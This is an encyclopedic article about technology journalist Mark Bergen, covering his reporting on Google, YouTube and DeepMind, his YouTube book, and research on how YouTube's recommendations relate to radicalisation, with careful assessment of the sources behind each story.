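# Mark Bergen: technology journalist from Ad Age and Recode to Bloomberg

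## Career from Ad Age and Recode to Bloomberg in London

Mark Bergen is an American technology journalist who works for Bloomberg News in London. He is best known for his reporting on Google and its video site, YouTube, including a 2019 investigation of YouTube and a 2022 book on its history, *Like, Comment, Subscribe*. He now covers technology in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, along with artificial intelligence and defence. Before Bloomberg, he worked for Advertising Age (Ad Age), an advertising trade publication, and then for Recode, a technology news site.

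### Education and freelance work in India

Bergen graduated in 2007 from the College of Wooster, a liberal arts college in Ohio, with a degree in sociology. The college's alumni profile, *Mark Bergen ’07 publishes book on YouTube* (2022), traces his choice of sociology to a class on the sociology of religion. He also took courses in religious studies and communication, and told the college it had taught him to "jump from subject to subject and be a successful generalist". After graduating he worked for non-profits, freelanced as a journalist and took a master's degree in public policy at the University of Chicago. He started writing about technology full-time only after graduate school.

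Before he joined Ad Age, Bergen reported from Bangalore, the centre of India's technology industry. *Ad Age reporter Bergen to cover Google for Re/code* (Roush, 2015) lists The New York Times, Reuters, The Wall Street Journal, Quartz and The Caravan, an Indian magazine, among the publications that ran his work. His Penguin Random House author biography, *Mark Bergen*, adds Time and The New Yorker. He also wrote reports and analyses on India and Sri Lanka for the Economist Intelligence Unit, The Economist Group's research arm.

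### Ad Age and the Google beat at Recode

Bergen's beat at Ad Age, in New York, was mobile carriers (the companies that sell phone service), devices and advertising. A beat reporter covers a company or subject continuously, while a freelancer sells articles one at a time to whichever editor wants them. Writing about the same few companies every week lets a reporter get to know their former employees, rivals and customers, and notice when a routine announcement departs from what the company was doing a month earlier.

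Recode, which then styled itself Re/code, hired Bergen to cover Google from San Francisco, starting on 13 April 2015. The job was close to his earlier coverage of mobile phones and advertising, since Google earns most of its money from advertising and makes Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones.

Bergen explained why he wanted the job in an email to Chris Roush, who tracks job moves among business journalists. "Google is the world's most fascinating company," he wrote. He said that it touched everyone's life and was spreading into "untold industries" while its main business and its reputation as an innovator were "under assault". He added that there was no better place than Re/code for "ruthless coverage" of the company.

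### How Alphabet, Google, YouTube and DeepMind fit together

In August 2015, four months after Bergen started covering Google, its chief executive, Larry Page, who had founded it with Sergey Brin, announced a new parent company called Alphabet. Page and Pichai described the arrangement in *Google Announces Plans for New Operating Structure*. Alphabet is a holding company, which means its main business is owning other companies. It replaced Google on the stock market, every Google share became an Alphabet share, and Google became a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet.

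Google kept the internet products, including search, maps, Android and the Chrome browser. Sundar Pichai, who had been running product and engineering for those businesses, became Google's chief executive. YouTube also stayed inside Google, with its own name and chief executive, Susan Wojcicki. Page moved the ventures he considered "pretty far afield" out of Google and directly under Alphabet. They included Calico, which works on longevity; a life sciences unit that was developing a contact lens to measure glucose; and the X laboratory, which had a drone delivery project. Two investment arms, Ventures and Capital, also moved directly under Alphabet.

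DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, one of its own research teams, to form Google DeepMind. A reporter covering Alphabet has to follow a search and advertising company, a video site, an AI laboratory and various smaller, largely unrelated businesses.

The reorganisation affected what a reporter could find out. Page promised that, from the fourth-quarter results onwards, Alphabet would report Google's finances separately from the combined finances of its other businesses. Outsiders would see what those businesses earned and lost together, but not how any single one was doing. Page also wanted a strong chief executive to run each business, while he and Brin oversaw how money was shared out. Under that model, a reporter could learn a good deal about a business from the arrival or departure of its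 head. The two Recode stories that Bloomberg later picked out from Bergen's work were both about who ran what.

### Two Recode scoops and their anonymous sources

Both stories relied on anonymous sources. A reporter knows who an anonymous source is and how they got the information, but agrees not to publish their name, often because an employer might retaliate. Readers therefore can't judge the source's position and motives for themselves. A careful reporter partly makes up for this by finding a second, independent source, looking for documents, and asking the company to respond to the claim before publication.

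The first story appeared on 12 January 2016. According to Telecompaper's *Google names VP for virtual reality*, Recode reported, citing multiple sources, that Google was setting up a virtual reality division and that Pichai was moving a key deputy, Clay Bavor, to run it. Bavor had run Google's apps, including Gmail, Drive and Docs. Since 2014 he had also overseen Cardboard, a basic viewer that turns a phone into a virtual reality headset. The apps would pass to Diane Greene, a senior vice president.

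A Google spokesperson confirmed the changes to Recode but would say nothing more. Reuters' *Google Creates Virtual Reality Division* (2016) credited Recode, which had relied on unnamed sources, with reporting the appointment first. Within about a day, a named spokesman, Joshua Cruz, had confirmed Bavor's new role to Reuters, which also noticed that Bavor's Twitter profile already gave the new title. In Fortune, Vanian's *Google Takes Big Step In Its Virtual Reality Push* (2016) took the move to mean that Google was "getting serious" about the technology. The best support for that reading was Recode's report that Bavor, who ran some of Google's most heavily used products, was leaving them to work on virtual reality full-time.

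The second story, in August 2016, had less support when it was published. Recode reported that Bill Maris, the founder and chief executive of Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV (formerly Google Ventures), was leaving and that David Krane, a managing partner there, would replace him. According to Reuters' *Google Ventures CEO Bill Maris Quits* (2016), Recode cited sources, and a GV spokeswoman declined to comment. Without confirmation from GV, readers at that point could rely only on Recode's judgement of its sources.

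On the evening of 10 August, Primack (2016) reported Maris's departure as a fact in *Bill Maris Steps Down as CEO of Google Ventures*. The next morning, Clancy (2016) in *Data Sheet* quoted what Maris had told Recode about the future, "Maybe I'll become a magician, it's hard to say," which confirmed the story on the record.

Maris's exit mattered because GV, which he had started in 2009, had since invested in more than 300 companies, including Uber. Recode's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Ventures CEO and Founder Bill Maris Is Leaving*, reported that GV had more than $2.4 billion under management in 2015 and had cut back its investments in Europe. Krane, his successor, had been one of Google's first corporate communications managers.

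MediaPost's *Google Ventures Losing Head* (2016) quoted a sentence in which Recode counted Maris as the third high-ranking executive in recent months to leave an Alphabet unit outside the main search business, and described the company as continuing to "stumble" through its reorganisation. Reuters also noted the run of departures, and mentioned that Chris Urmson, the chief technical officer of the self-driving car project, had left the week before. It is harder to say whether the departures amounted to stumbling. Clancy, writing in Fortune about Maris's resignation, thought it sounded like "the course of natural selection". The anonymous sources established that Maris was going and who would take over, but they could not settle what his departure meant for Alphabet.

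### Bloomberg in San Francisco

Bloomberg announced a month later that it had hired Bergen, by then a senior editor at Recode. Roush (2016) published the staff message on 13 September in *Bloomberg hires Recode's Bergen to cover Google*. In it, the team leader Jillian Ward wrote that Bergen had "kept us on our toes" at Recode, and gave the Maris departure and the virtual reality unit as examples of news he had broken. Her praise carries some weight because she was competing with him on the same story, although a message welcoming a new colleague is unlikely to include criticism. Bergen started at Bloomberg in New York on 26 September 2016 and later moved to its San Francisco bureau, where he stayed for more than six years. He continued to cover Alphabet and Google.

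Other outlets syndicate much of what he wrote there, republishing Bloomberg articles in full under the original byline. Fortune does this regularly and adds Bloomberg's name, so a typical byline reads "By Mark Bergen and Bloomberg". Syndication brings an article more readers but no additional evidence, because the republished version relies on the same reporting.

Between early December 2019 and 10 January 2020, Bergen wrote syndicated stories, alone or with colleagues, about Page and Brin stepping down from running Alphabet and about a YouTube ban on clips that insult or threaten people because of their race or sexual orientation. He and Ryan Gallagher reported on declining transparency and rising internal conflict at Google. He also covered the retirement of David Drummond, Alphabet's top lawyer, after questions about Drummond's conduct. Executive changes, the subject of both Recode scoops,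 were still a large part of his work, but YouTube's rules and the mood among Google's staff were now a large part of it too.

Towards the end of his time in San Francisco, Bergen moved to covering climate technology. In December 2022, in an article that Fortune republished, he and Brian Eckhouse reported that an energy company backed by Bill Gates planned to build a $760 million factory in West Virginia. He still did some reporting on Google, and the following month he shared a byline with Julia Love and Davey Alba on Alphabet's decision to cut 12,000 jobs.

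### London

Around January 2023 Brad Stone, who ran Bloomberg's global technology coverage, told staff that Bergen would move to the technology team in London. In the memo, which Talking Biz News published, Stone called Bergen a "distinguished climate tech reporter and resident YouTube expert" and said he would cover European startups and venture capital. In August 2023, according to *Mark Bergen* on the media database Qwoted, he reported that Omers Ventures, the venture capital arm of a Canadian pension plan, was pulling out of Europe, where it had set up a $332 million fund in 2019. A spokesperson for the pension plan confirmed the withdrawal.

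Bergen's previous beat was a single corporation and its subsidiaries. In London he covers venture capital, startups and technology across the region for both Bloomberg News and the magazine Businessweek, according to a speaker biography from Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki. Fortune carried two of his stories in the first nine days of August 2024. One reported that Bending Spoons, the Italian software company behind Evernote and Meetup, had acquired the file-sharing service WeTransfer. The other, written with Ellen Milligan, covered British plans for tougher social media rules after Elon Musk's comments on riots in the country.

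Bergen's role has since shifted towards longer work. In October, Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg's Bergen to write more features, investigations* that he would spend more of his time on features and investigations while still covering startups. He also took on some editing. His investigations of European AI companies date from this period.

*Bloomberg's Bergen promoted to senior reporter* (Roush, 2026) announced his current title on 27 January 2026. Bergen kept the regional technology beat and some editing duties, and added artificial intelligence and defence. Neither subject was new to him. The media database Prowly lists a late 2025 Bloomberg newsletter in which he previewed a London technology summit under the headline "Europe's Sovereign Tech Push Moves Capital to Rockets, Drones and War". As far as public announcements show, he still held the post in December 2026.

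## The YouTube investigation and book, built on interviews with insiders

Bergen investigated what YouTube's managers knew about false and extreme videos on the site, and what they did when employees raised concerns. Bloomberg published the investigation on 2 April 2019 under the headline *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, and the Daily Herald, a newspaper in suburban Chicago, ran a syndicated copy. Bergen spoke with more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. Most of those he cited were anonymous because they feared retaliation, but Micah Schaffer, who wrote YouTube's early content policies, and Yonatan Zunger, a former Google privacy engineer, gave their names.

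Bergen's main charge was that YouTube put engagement (views, time spent and interactions) above other goals, and that its leaders were "unable or unwilling" to act on warnings for fear that engagement would fall. One person who had worked for Susan Wojcicki, the chief executive, said she would "never put her fingers on the scale". YouTube refused to make Wojcicki or other executives available. A spokeswoman denied that Wojcicki was inattentive and that the company put engagement first.

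### The billion-hour goal and Zunger's proposal

In 2012 YouTube concluded that the more people watched, the more advertisements it could run, and that the best way to keep them watching was to recommend another video. Salar Kamangar, who ran the company at the time, set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. To reach it, YouTube rebuilt its recommendation system, the software that predicts which video a viewer will watch next. YouTube was about a third of the way there when Wojcicki took over in 2014. The following year it began using a neural network, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data, to make better predictions. It met the goal in October 2016.

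None of this depends on anonymous sources. Wojcicki had described the goal to the investor John Doerr for his 2018 book, and said it gave her technical staff "a North Star". Three Google engineers had published a paper on the neural network. One of them, Paul Covington, told a conference in March 2017 that engineers increased whichever metric the product division told them to.

It is harder to show which videos benefited. Bergen wrote that a formula had emerged, "Outrage equals attention", and quoted Brittan Heller, a Harvard fellow, who said people on the political fringes had learned to exploit it. Some YouTube engineers called the problem of troublesome videos that broke no rules "bad virality". The nickname is good evidence that staff recognised a problem, but Bergen had no figures for how much of the viewing came from recommendations.

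Before he left Google in 2016, Zunger had suggested a remedy in which YouTube would keep videos that were "close to the line" on the site but stop recommending them. He argued that people acting in bad faith quickly learn where the limits are and stay just inside them. The proposal reached YouTube's head of policy, but the company turned it down. In January 2019 YouTube adopted much the same idea, under the name "borderline content", and a month later it put some anti-vaccination videos in that category.

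This is the strongest part of Bergen's article because it names the source, Zunger, and describes a specific proposal. The company later did what Zunger had suggested, so YouTube had the option at least two years before using it. Zunger told Bergen he was confident that those who rejected it were "deeply wrong", but the episode can't show how many people would have watched something else if YouTube had agreed in 2016.

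YouTube replied that it had already changed what the system aimed for. The spokeswoman said that it had added a measure of "social responsibility" in late 2016, which counted shares, likes and dislikes, and that since 2017 it had recommended videos using a metric called "responsibility", which included surveys of viewers' satisfaction. Shares, likes and dislikes are interactions, so they also fall within Bergen's definition of engagement. YouTube would not describe the metric more fully, so outsiders could not judge how much difference it made.

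Some of the other charges have less support. One person said that after a video on the site's trending page called victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting "crisis actors", managers rejected a proposal to limit the page to vetted news sources. That person didn't know why. A former executive said lawyers had told employees outside the moderation teams not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken YouTube's legal protection. The executive said the lawyers never put this in writing, so no document could confirm it.

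A former employee said YouTube's "trust and safety" staff had fewer than 20 people at the end of 2017. The spokeswoman said the unit had since grown "significantly" but gave no number, adding that Google was bringing the number of people working on content issues to 10,000. The two figures are compatible because the unit oversaw content policies, while the 10,000 covers people across Google.

Two people also described an experiment in early 2018, in which an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing it. YouTube said that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform", a claim Gizmodo called "strange" in an article excerpted in MediaWell's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well*. Neither Bergen's sources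 nor YouTube provided the numbers. Both could be right, because a category with enough videos can have high total engagement even if most of them do badly.

### Project Bean

In late 2016 YouTube's managers were more worried about video creators, many of whom were unhappy about their pay. YouTube gives creators a share of the revenue from advertisements on their own videos. Wojcicki and her deputies planned to replace this with a system called Project Bean, which three former senior employees described to Bergen. YouTube would pool its income and divide it according to how many people watched each video and for how long, even if the video carried no advertisements. The plan was meant to help creators whose work advertisers avoided, such as those who made sex education videos.

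The plan would also have paid creators whose videos became popular by provoking outrage. One person involved thought that Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist who created Infowars, would probably have become one of the highest-paid people on YouTube. Programmers worked on the plan for at least a year, and in October 2017 Wojcicki presented it to Google's leadership, but her boss, Sundar Pichai, turned it down.

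Bergen's sources gave different reasons for the decision. Two people familiar with the exchange said that Pichai was partly concerned about "filter bubbles", in which software keeps showing people material that matches what they already believe. Another person said the company dropped the plan because it would have made paying creators too complicated. YouTube declined to comment. Both explanations could be true, since the first two sources said filter bubbles were only part of the reason. If those two were right, Project Bean complicates the charge in the headline, because YouTube's managers had pushed a plan built on engagement but the head of Google stopped it partly over the harm it might do.

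### What the figure of 170 million counts

Bergen reported that fewer than twenty channels that had spread false claims about vaccines had "reached over 170 million viewers", a figure from Moonshot CVE, a London firm that studies extremism. He also reported that YouTube had recommended other conspiracy videos to many of those viewers. In a tweet reprinted by Boing Boing (2019), he wrote "people" instead of "viewers". Bloomberg's list of takeaways described the audience as built up "over a decade".

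The 170 million figure covers ten years, so it represents a much smaller audience than it would if it covered only the measles outbreak that prompted the research. It also includes the channels' videos on other subjects. For example, Moonshot named iHealthTube.com as one of the most consistent sources of anti-vaccination theories, but one of the channel's most popular videos, with over 7 million views, claimed that every cancer "can be cured in weeks".

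The figure may not count people. YouTube shows the public how many views a video has, but not how many different people watched it, and neither the article nor the takeaways explained how Moonshot converted views into a number of people. If the firm added up views, someone who watched ten videos would count ten times. The safest reading is that these channels built a very large cumulative audience, an unknown part of which watched videos about vaccines.

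### *Like, Comment, Subscribe*

Bergen started work on a book about YouTube at the end of 2019, and Viking, a Penguin Random House imprint, published it on 6 September 2022. In *Mark Bergen takes us inside the black box*, an interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, he said the project took almost two and a half years of full-time work and that the pandemic prevented most of the in-person meetings he had planned. YouTube cooperated to some extent, and about a dozen current employees spoke on the record.

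People who had worked at YouTube in its early years were more willing to talk. Many had left long ago, and some disliked what Google had done with the site they built. Bergen therefore had good access to the company's early history, but some of his most forthcoming sources had a grievance. Kamangar, who had set the billion-hour goal, did not speak to him. Google's founders didn't either, Bergen told Niki Christoff on the podcast Tech'ed Up.

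Bergen argues in the book that YouTube created a new mass medium "programmed not by editors, artists, or educators but by algorithms", a line quoted in Open Letters Review's *Like, Comment, Subscribe by Mark Bergen*. In the early years, employees picked the homepage videos. Software gradually took over, and in 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by how long people watched instead of how often they clicked.

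Bergen's account of that change is more sympathetic in the interviews about the book than in the 2019 article. He told Patel that clicks had been a poor measure, because people were using misleading titles and pictures to attract viewers who left within seconds. YouTube also saw television as its main competitor. Its viewers spent about five minutes a day on the site, while Americans watched four or five hours of television. Bergen thought the new metric brought better videos to the surface. But it also favoured anything long and cheap to make, including gaming videos, beauty diaries and alt-right podcasts. Joe Penna, who had become a star with elaborate one-minute films, lost his audience.

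The book also helps explain why YouTube rejected ideas like Zunger's. In Fresh Air's *How YouTube became one of the planet's most influential media businesses* (2022), host Dave Davies asked about Matthew Mengerink, who joined the company in 2015 and was troubled that it was reinforcing people's prejudices. Bergen said that Mengerink was one of several people who had raised concerns, and that some had suggested the company stop recommending videos that barely stayed within its rules. Several of them told Bergen about the same two objections from the company. YouTube worried that choosing what not to recommend could affect its legal protection from liability for what users post. Its managers also believed that "the audience is king" and that employees in Northern California shouldn't impose their own preferences, so the idea was "un-Googley".

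Bergen added that YouTube wanted every decision to work consistently for all viewers and creators, in every country and language. A rule about Holocaust denial might be fairly easy to write, but the company would then have to decide how to handle discussions of caste in India.

Much of the book is about creators. YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with about 30 popular channels in 2007, and by 2022 it shared it with more than two million, who keep 55 per cent of the money from advertisements on their videos. Bergen described this to Davies as a "sprawling kind of gig economy" in which creators depend on the company for income but have no guarantees or health care from it, and often hear from it only through automated emails. Many complained of burnout. Successful creators saw from their figures that regular output brought larger audiences, though YouTube didn't order anyone to publish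 constantly. Ingrid Nilsen, an early star of beauty videos, left after about a decade.

In 2017 advertisers boycotted YouTube after finding their brands on extremist videos. Bergen told Patel that the company thought it could get through the boycott without major structural changes, until a second crisis over children's videos late that year. Some videos showed adults dressed as Spider-Man or Elsa from *Frozen* in sexual or disturbing scenes. On Toy Freaks, the site's 68th most popular channel, a father filmed his daughters, sometimes while they were vomiting or in extreme pain. YouTube removed it and many other channels, and raised the number of subscribers and viewing hours that creators needed to earn money from ads.

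In 2018 a creator who was angry about the changes opened fire at YouTube's campus; she was the only person who died. Bergen said he did not think YouTube was responsible for the attack. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company for violating a children's privacy law, and Bergen told Patel that regulation had made YouTube "demonstrably better in quality" for children.

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting. Kirkus Reviews called *Like, Comment, Subscribe* a "powerful insight into a ubiquitous yet still shadowy company". Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review, thought it the most comprehensive study of YouTube so far, but found Bergen "curiously gentle, even slightly starstruck" about its celebrities. He cited Bergen's comparison of Logan Paul, who had filmed a dead body in a Japanese forest, to a "beefy Disney prince". Another review, excerpted by Book Marks, credited Bergen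 with mostly keeping his opinions out of the story. The reviewer wanted more on how Silicon Valley's shared political outlook affects moderation, and wished Bergen had tried harder to answer an early employee's question about whether YouTube is "net negative or net positive for society".

Bergen told Patel "the jury is still out" on YouTube's effect on society and politics. This is much more cautious than the publisher's description of the book, which refers to "an outrage and addiction machine". He has firmer opinions about scrutiny of the site. In the Lawfare podcast *Mark Bergen on the Rise and Rise of YouTube* (Patja, Jurecic and Bergen, 2022), he called it "criminally undercovered", and he told Christoff he hoped pressure from regulators would make it more transparent, though he added that regulators often get things wrong.

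### Studies of what YouTube's viewers watch

Interviews with insiders can establish who warned whom, what managers decided and sometimes why, but not how many viewers watched extreme videos because of a recommendation. Researchers have tried to measure that in other ways, but almost all of their work concerns political extremism, so it doesn't test what Bergen reported about vaccines or children's videos. It also matters whether their data come from before or after January 2019, when YouTube stopped recommending borderline content.

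The best evidence from before the change comes from Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020). They studied the browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, and three of those four years came before the change. The researchers found no trend towards more extreme videos during viewing sessions. Such a trend would be expected if recommendations were leading people step by step towards extremism. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right websites, which suggests they were looking for this material. However, the histories didn't record which videos YouTube had recommended.

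Ribeiro and colleagues reached a more worrying result in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They tracked commenters across 349 channels, using comments mostly from before the change, and found that people who commented on milder channels often went on to comment on alt-right ones. They also collected recommendations between May and July 2019, just after the change. These led to alt-right channels from the milder ones, but not directly from mainstream news. The comments don't show whether recommendations caused people to move to alt-right channels.

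In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Their 1,181 American participants installed a browser extension between July and December 2020, well after the change. Only 6 per cent watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15 per cent watched one from an "alternative" channel, the researchers' term for channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Most of this viewing came from people who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind.

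The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", cases in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3 per cent of participants and accounted for 0.01 per cent of video visits. Chen and colleagues consider these figures a minimum, and point out that even a rare effect could matter on a site as large as YouTube. They also say the most susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019.

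In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), Haroon and colleagues trained automated accounts to imitate viewers with different politics, and found that YouTube's recommendations matched those politics and became progressively more extreme. This audit also came after the change, so the problem had not disappeared. But a person can ignore recommendations that an automated account is programmed to follow. This helps explain why *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, reports that six of seven studies implicated the system in pathways to extremist content, while Chen and colleagues found that few people took them.

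Watching a more partisan video doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, either. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants received recommendations that mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, while others received an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people chose to watch but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The recommendations came from after the 2019 change, but the researchers made them more slanted than YouTube's own. They could not rule out effects from years of viewing, on a small vulnerable group, or from earlier versions of YouTube's system.

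YouTube itself provided the most direct figure for what Zunger's proposal might have achieved. According to Chen and colleagues, the company said its 2019 changes had halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation through recommendations. If that is right, rejecting the idea in 2016 had serious consequences, but when Chen and colleagues published their study, nobody outside YouTube had checked the figure against viewing data.

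## News reporting on Google's AI work and DeepMind

While reporting on YouTube, Bergen also covered Google's work on artificial intelligence, including a 2018 staff revolt over Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Most employees outside the cloud division learned of the contract only five months after Google signed it. More than 4,000 people at the company signed a petition against it, and some resigned. Google then promised not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons but left it free to sell to the military.

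### The engineers who refused to build an air gap

Two weeks later Bergen reported that a smaller protest had come first. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), a group of influential engineers in the cloud division had refused earlier that year to work on an air gap, a feature that "physically separates computers from others on a network", in Bergen's words as quoted in CyberTalk's *Air gap technology Google engineers uphold original company motto* (2018).

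Cloud companies usually keep several customers' data on the same servers. With an air gap, a government agency has hardware to itself, so it knows where its data is and can wipe it. Amazon and Microsoft had already set up separate government clouds and held "High" security certificates, which allowed them to handle classified data. Google had a "Moderate" certificate, enough for almost 80 per cent of government cloud contracts but not for the most sensitive ones. Bergen wrote that without measures such as the air gap, Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud deal worth at least $10 billion. Jim Reavis, who ran the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, doubted that an air gap was useful security, though he said it gave customers "psychological" comfort.

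Four current and former employees told Bergen about the refusal. They asked for anonymity and declined to name the engineers, whom admiring colleagues called the "Group of Nine". They said the group was not convinced that Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had told the engineers he would postpone the feature, while another said the group had reduced its scope. Bergen wrote that it was unclear whether Google had dropped the air gap or still planned to build it.

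With four sources, it is fairly safe to accept that the refusal happened. The sources' claim that it was a catalyst for the larger protests is harder to test, because thousands of employees had their own reasons to object to Maven.

The firmest evidence in the article is an email from Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division. She had told staff that Maven was worth $9 million, but according to later reports, Google expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million in time. In the email, which she sent to staff on 8 June and Bloomberg saw, Greene wrote that she "did not always have accurate information" and that $9 million was wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". She did not give the right figure in the passages Bergen quoted, so the $250 million still rested on the earlier reports.

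One former employee, Tyler Breisacher, let Bergen use his name. Breisacher, a software developer at Google from 2011 to April 2018, complained that the company had not explained the contract clearly. He said managers seemed surprised that it was so controversial, and that in earlier years "it felt like you were really listened to". A former senior executive gave an example from 2013, when several engineers threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped the US government with surveillance. The executive said Hölzle told the engineers he supported them.

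### Fired activists and a new Pentagon contract

In November 2019 Google fired four employees. The company accused them of violating data security, while critics said it was retaliating against them for protesting. Bergen, Gerrit De Vynck and Ryan Gallagher reported both explanations in a story that Fortune syndicated. A week later Bergen and Josh Eidelson reported that employees whom Google had fired amid the activism planned to file a federal labour complaint. US law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, so the legality of the firings depended largely on Google's motive, which early news reports could not establish.

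Bergen continued to cover protests by technology workers. In June 2020 he reported that Google employees had asked Pichai to end the company's work with the police. That December he and Eidelson wrote about a growing staff fight over the ouster of a leading AI researcher, according to Fortune's list of Bergen's syndicated stories.

Google has since returned to the kind of work that its employees opposed in 2018. It dropped the ban on weapons from its AI principles in 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI systems for classified work, even as its own researchers protested. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed a protest letter, complained to Bloomberg that Google mostly told employees to trust its leaders to sign good contracts, a remark that The Next Web repeated.

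Nolan (2026) wrote in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the employees' leverage now appears limited. Bergen had pointed to weaknesses in their position eight years earlier. Only about 5 per cent of full-time staff had signed the Maven petition, and the air gap was simple enough that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it.

### Mustafa Suleyman's leave from DeepMind

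After the uproar over Maven, Google formed a small internal group to vet particular AI projects. One member was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who ran the division that looked for practical uses of the lab's research. On 21 August 2019, Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that Suleyman was on leave "after controversy over some of the projects he led".

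The controversy they described was about health data. Suleyman had built DeepMind's health team up to 100 people. Its first product was Streams, an app that helps doctors identify patients at risk of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital, had broken the law by giving DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records. Suleyman apologised at the time. In late 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health, and Suleyman lost day-to-day control of the work.

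DeepMind confirmed that Suleyman was away but did not say why. "Mustafa is taking time out right now after 10 hectic years," a spokeswoman told Turner and Bergen. Suleyman did not answer their emails. The next day, Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019) reported that DeepMind described the decision as mutual and said it expected him back by the end of the year.

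Turner and Bergen were right about the leave, but they did not establish its cause. Their word "after" strictly gives only the order of events, though many readers would take it as an explanation. Digital Health wrote that Bloomberg had linked the leave to the disputes over health data. In the copy that Fortune published, Turner and Bergen cited no named or anonymous source for that link.

A different explanation emerged in January 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had taken away most of Suleyman's management duties in 2019 after employees complained that he had bullied them. Suleyman, who had since moved to Google, acknowledged that he had driven people too hard and apologised. The dispute over patient records may have added to his difficulties, but his statement was about how he had treated staff, so the 2019 article probably pointed readers towards the wrong cause.

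### "Google, the sleeping giant"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many analysts thought Google had fallen behind in AI. The company put its AI research under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and told the lab to focus on large language models that could compete with OpenAI's. In *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, published on 25 November 2025, Bergen and Purnell (2025) argued that Google was no longer behind. The headline quotes Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research.

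Google had just released Gemini 3, which topped two closely watched rankings. LMArena ranks models by having people compare their answers and vote for the better one, and Humanity's Last Exam tests them on very hard academic questions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Gemini 3 "clearly a tier 1 LLM" (large language model).

But Bergen and Purnell based most of their case on economics. Google makes its own apps, the models behind them, and the cloud systems and chips that run the models. It can also train its models on data from its search index, Android phones and YouTube, and pay for all this out of its profits. OpenAI has to buy much of what it needs from suppliers, so in theory Google has lower costs and more control over how its products develop.

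The chips also bring in money. Google designed its tensor processing units, or TPUs, more than a decade ago to speed up search results, and for years it was effectively their only customer. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it would use up to a million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The technology publication The Information then reported that Meta was in talks to use them too. Alphabet's market value had risen by nearly $1 trillion since mid-October. The rise is good evidence that investors had changed their minds about Google, but it doesn't show that their new view was right.

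It was harder to tell how many people were choosing Gemini. Google said that 650 million people used the Gemini app, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The article didn't mention that Google's figure was monthly, which makes the two look closer than they are. The research firm Sensor Tower provided a fairer comparison, with 73 million downloads of Gemini's app a month as of October and 93 million of ChatGPT's, though downloads don't measure how often people use an app.

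Bergen and Purnell recorded other doubts. Google's cloud business had third-quarter revenue of $15.2 billion, up 34 per cent in a year, but Microsoft and Amazon each sold more than twice as much. Shah himself said that Google lagged behind Microsoft and Anthropic in getting businesses to adopt its AI. Meryem Arik, who runs the AI startup Doubleword, thought that TPUs appealed mostly to a handful of companies with very large computing bills. She said that customers become "locked into" Google's cloud because they can use the chips only there. Bergen and Purnell still concluded that companies no longer avoided being tied to Google as a single supplier, which was a broad conclusion to draw from one large contract and a report of talks about another.

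This article cited named analysts, company figures and public rankings instead of anonymous insiders. Readers could check most of the facts themselves, but Forrester analyst Thomas Husson's claim that Google was "back in the game" was a judgement about a competition that was still going on.

### What has happened since

Bergen and Purnell treated Google's chips as an advantage for both its models and its cloud business, and that argument has held up well. By May 2026 Google had agreed to share its chips with both Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). But the same demand left Google's own AI researchers waiting for computing power, since chips rented to Anthropic can't be used to develop Gemini. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reported that the cloud division grew 82 per cent in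 a quarter and linked the shortage to researchers' departures.

Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development for *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), published in The Business Times. Google had briefly led in models, but new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI had put it behind again, and in April Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. By August Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed that the model trailed rivals in areas such as coding.

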